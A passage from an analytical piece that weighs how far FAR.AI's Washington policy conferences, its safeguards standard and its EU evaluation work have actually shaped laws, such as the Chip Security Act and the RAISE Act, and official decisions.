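It is harder to find a rule that exists because of FAR.AI. In its accounts of the two Washington conferences, FAR.AI does not name any law, standard or official guideline that adopted one of its findings. No government appears to have adopted its Minimal Standard for Safeguards either, though FAR.AI published it only in July 2026.

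Lawmakers themselves brought up two bills at the conferences. Foster was already calling for chip location checks in 2025, before the committee vote on the Chip Security Act that he described the following year. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, spoke in 2025 about his RAISE Act, which would require safety plans and outside audits from large AI companies. The conferences may have helped both men find technical advice or allies, but the bills are not evidence that FAR.AI's research shaped the law.

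FAR.AI says on its event page, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy (TIAP) Conference 2026*, that the second conference built "strong, direct relationships" between policymakers and technical experts. That is plausible, since over 200 people spent two days together. But by the standard in FAR.AI's job notice, those relationships count only if officials then act differently. FAR.AI could ask the officials who attended whether they later consulted an expert they met there, and whether the advice changed a bill, a purchase or a test.

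The EU work will be harder to judge from outside, even if it succeeds. The new tests are private to the Commission, and a developer whose model fails one may fix the model without saying so publicly. If the Commission restricts a model because of CBRN risks, its published reasons might show whether the consortium's tests played a part.
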